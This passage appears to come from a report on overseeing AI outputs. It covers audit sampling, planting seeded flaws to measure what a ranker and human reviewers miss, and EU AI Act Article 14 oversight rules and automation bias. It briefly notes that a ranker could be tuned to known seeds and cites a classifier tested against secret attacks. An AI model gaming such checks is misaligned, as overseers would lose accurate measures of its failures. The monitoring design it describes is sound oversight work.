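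The other 100 audits a day cover the remaining 95,000 outputs, and they can detect only large failures. If the ranker started missing a fault that affected 1,000 of these outputs a day, the audits would probably reveal it within a week. Even after 20 days with no faults found, there could still be as many as 190 misses a day. A year of clean audits would lower that limit to about 15, but few companies would keep the same ranker that long.

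Seeded items give more precise results much sooner. If reviewers catch 75 of 100, their true catch rate for such items is roughly 66–83%. To test the ranker as well, the team should mix the seeds into the original 100,000 outputs. If the ranker's recall is 77%, the team would have to plant about 130 seeds for 100 to reach reviewers, and the 30 that the ranker left out would take no review time. If reviewers caught 75 of the 130, the end-to-end catch rate would be 58%, with a range of 49–66%.

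The seeds also let the team estimate the total number of bad outputs. If the team catches 58 real ones and its catch rate is 58%, the day's outputs contained about 100, with a range of 88 to 118. The estimate is accurate only if planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. If they are easier to find, the true total is higher.

A hundred seeds a day is too many to use routinely, because they would raise the share of bad items in the queue from 8% to about 18% and probably keep reviewers unusually alert. Twenty a day would still add up to 100 over a working week, and reviewers could check 80 more ranked outputs each day.

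The team should also keep some seeds secret from whoever tunes the ranker, so that it can't be tuned to them. Apollo Research kept a set of synthetic attacks secret from Anthropic while Anthropic strengthened its classifier against other attacks. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

The plan makes up for its two lost catches a day if the audits or seeds raise either the ranker's recall or the reviewers' catch rate by about three percentage points. That seems a reasonable risk for a team that has measured neither. A team with stable, well-measured rates could move most of the audit and seed reviews back to the top-ranked outputs.

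### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include systems for certain uses in education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and safety components of some products. Writing code inside an AI company would probably not by itself make an agent high-risk. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when a system provides information or recommendations for people's decisions.

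The article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

None of this applies yet. According to the law firm Cooley, amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the law's Annex III, such as education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Official technical standards are meant to help providers show that they comply, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

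Experimental evidence suggests that awareness is a weak remedy, since training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that providers must enable awareness, while the organisation using the system controls many of the causes of automation bias, including workload. They see a considerable risk that providers will only issue a notice. Providers might also design systems that encourage people to overrule correct outputs. *READY or Not* (2026) warns more generally that mandatory oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking.

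Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how much reviewers miss and does not specifically address items that a ranker never shows them. Laux and Ruschemeier expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce, because automation bias is difficult to prove when nobody knows the right decision. Seeded items would help, since the tester knows the right answer. A company could show half of its seeds with a reassuring machine score and half with no score, then compare the share that reviewers catch in each group. With 50 seeds in each group, the shares would have to differ by about 17 percentage points to stand out from chance. With 250 in each, a difference of about eight points would be enough.
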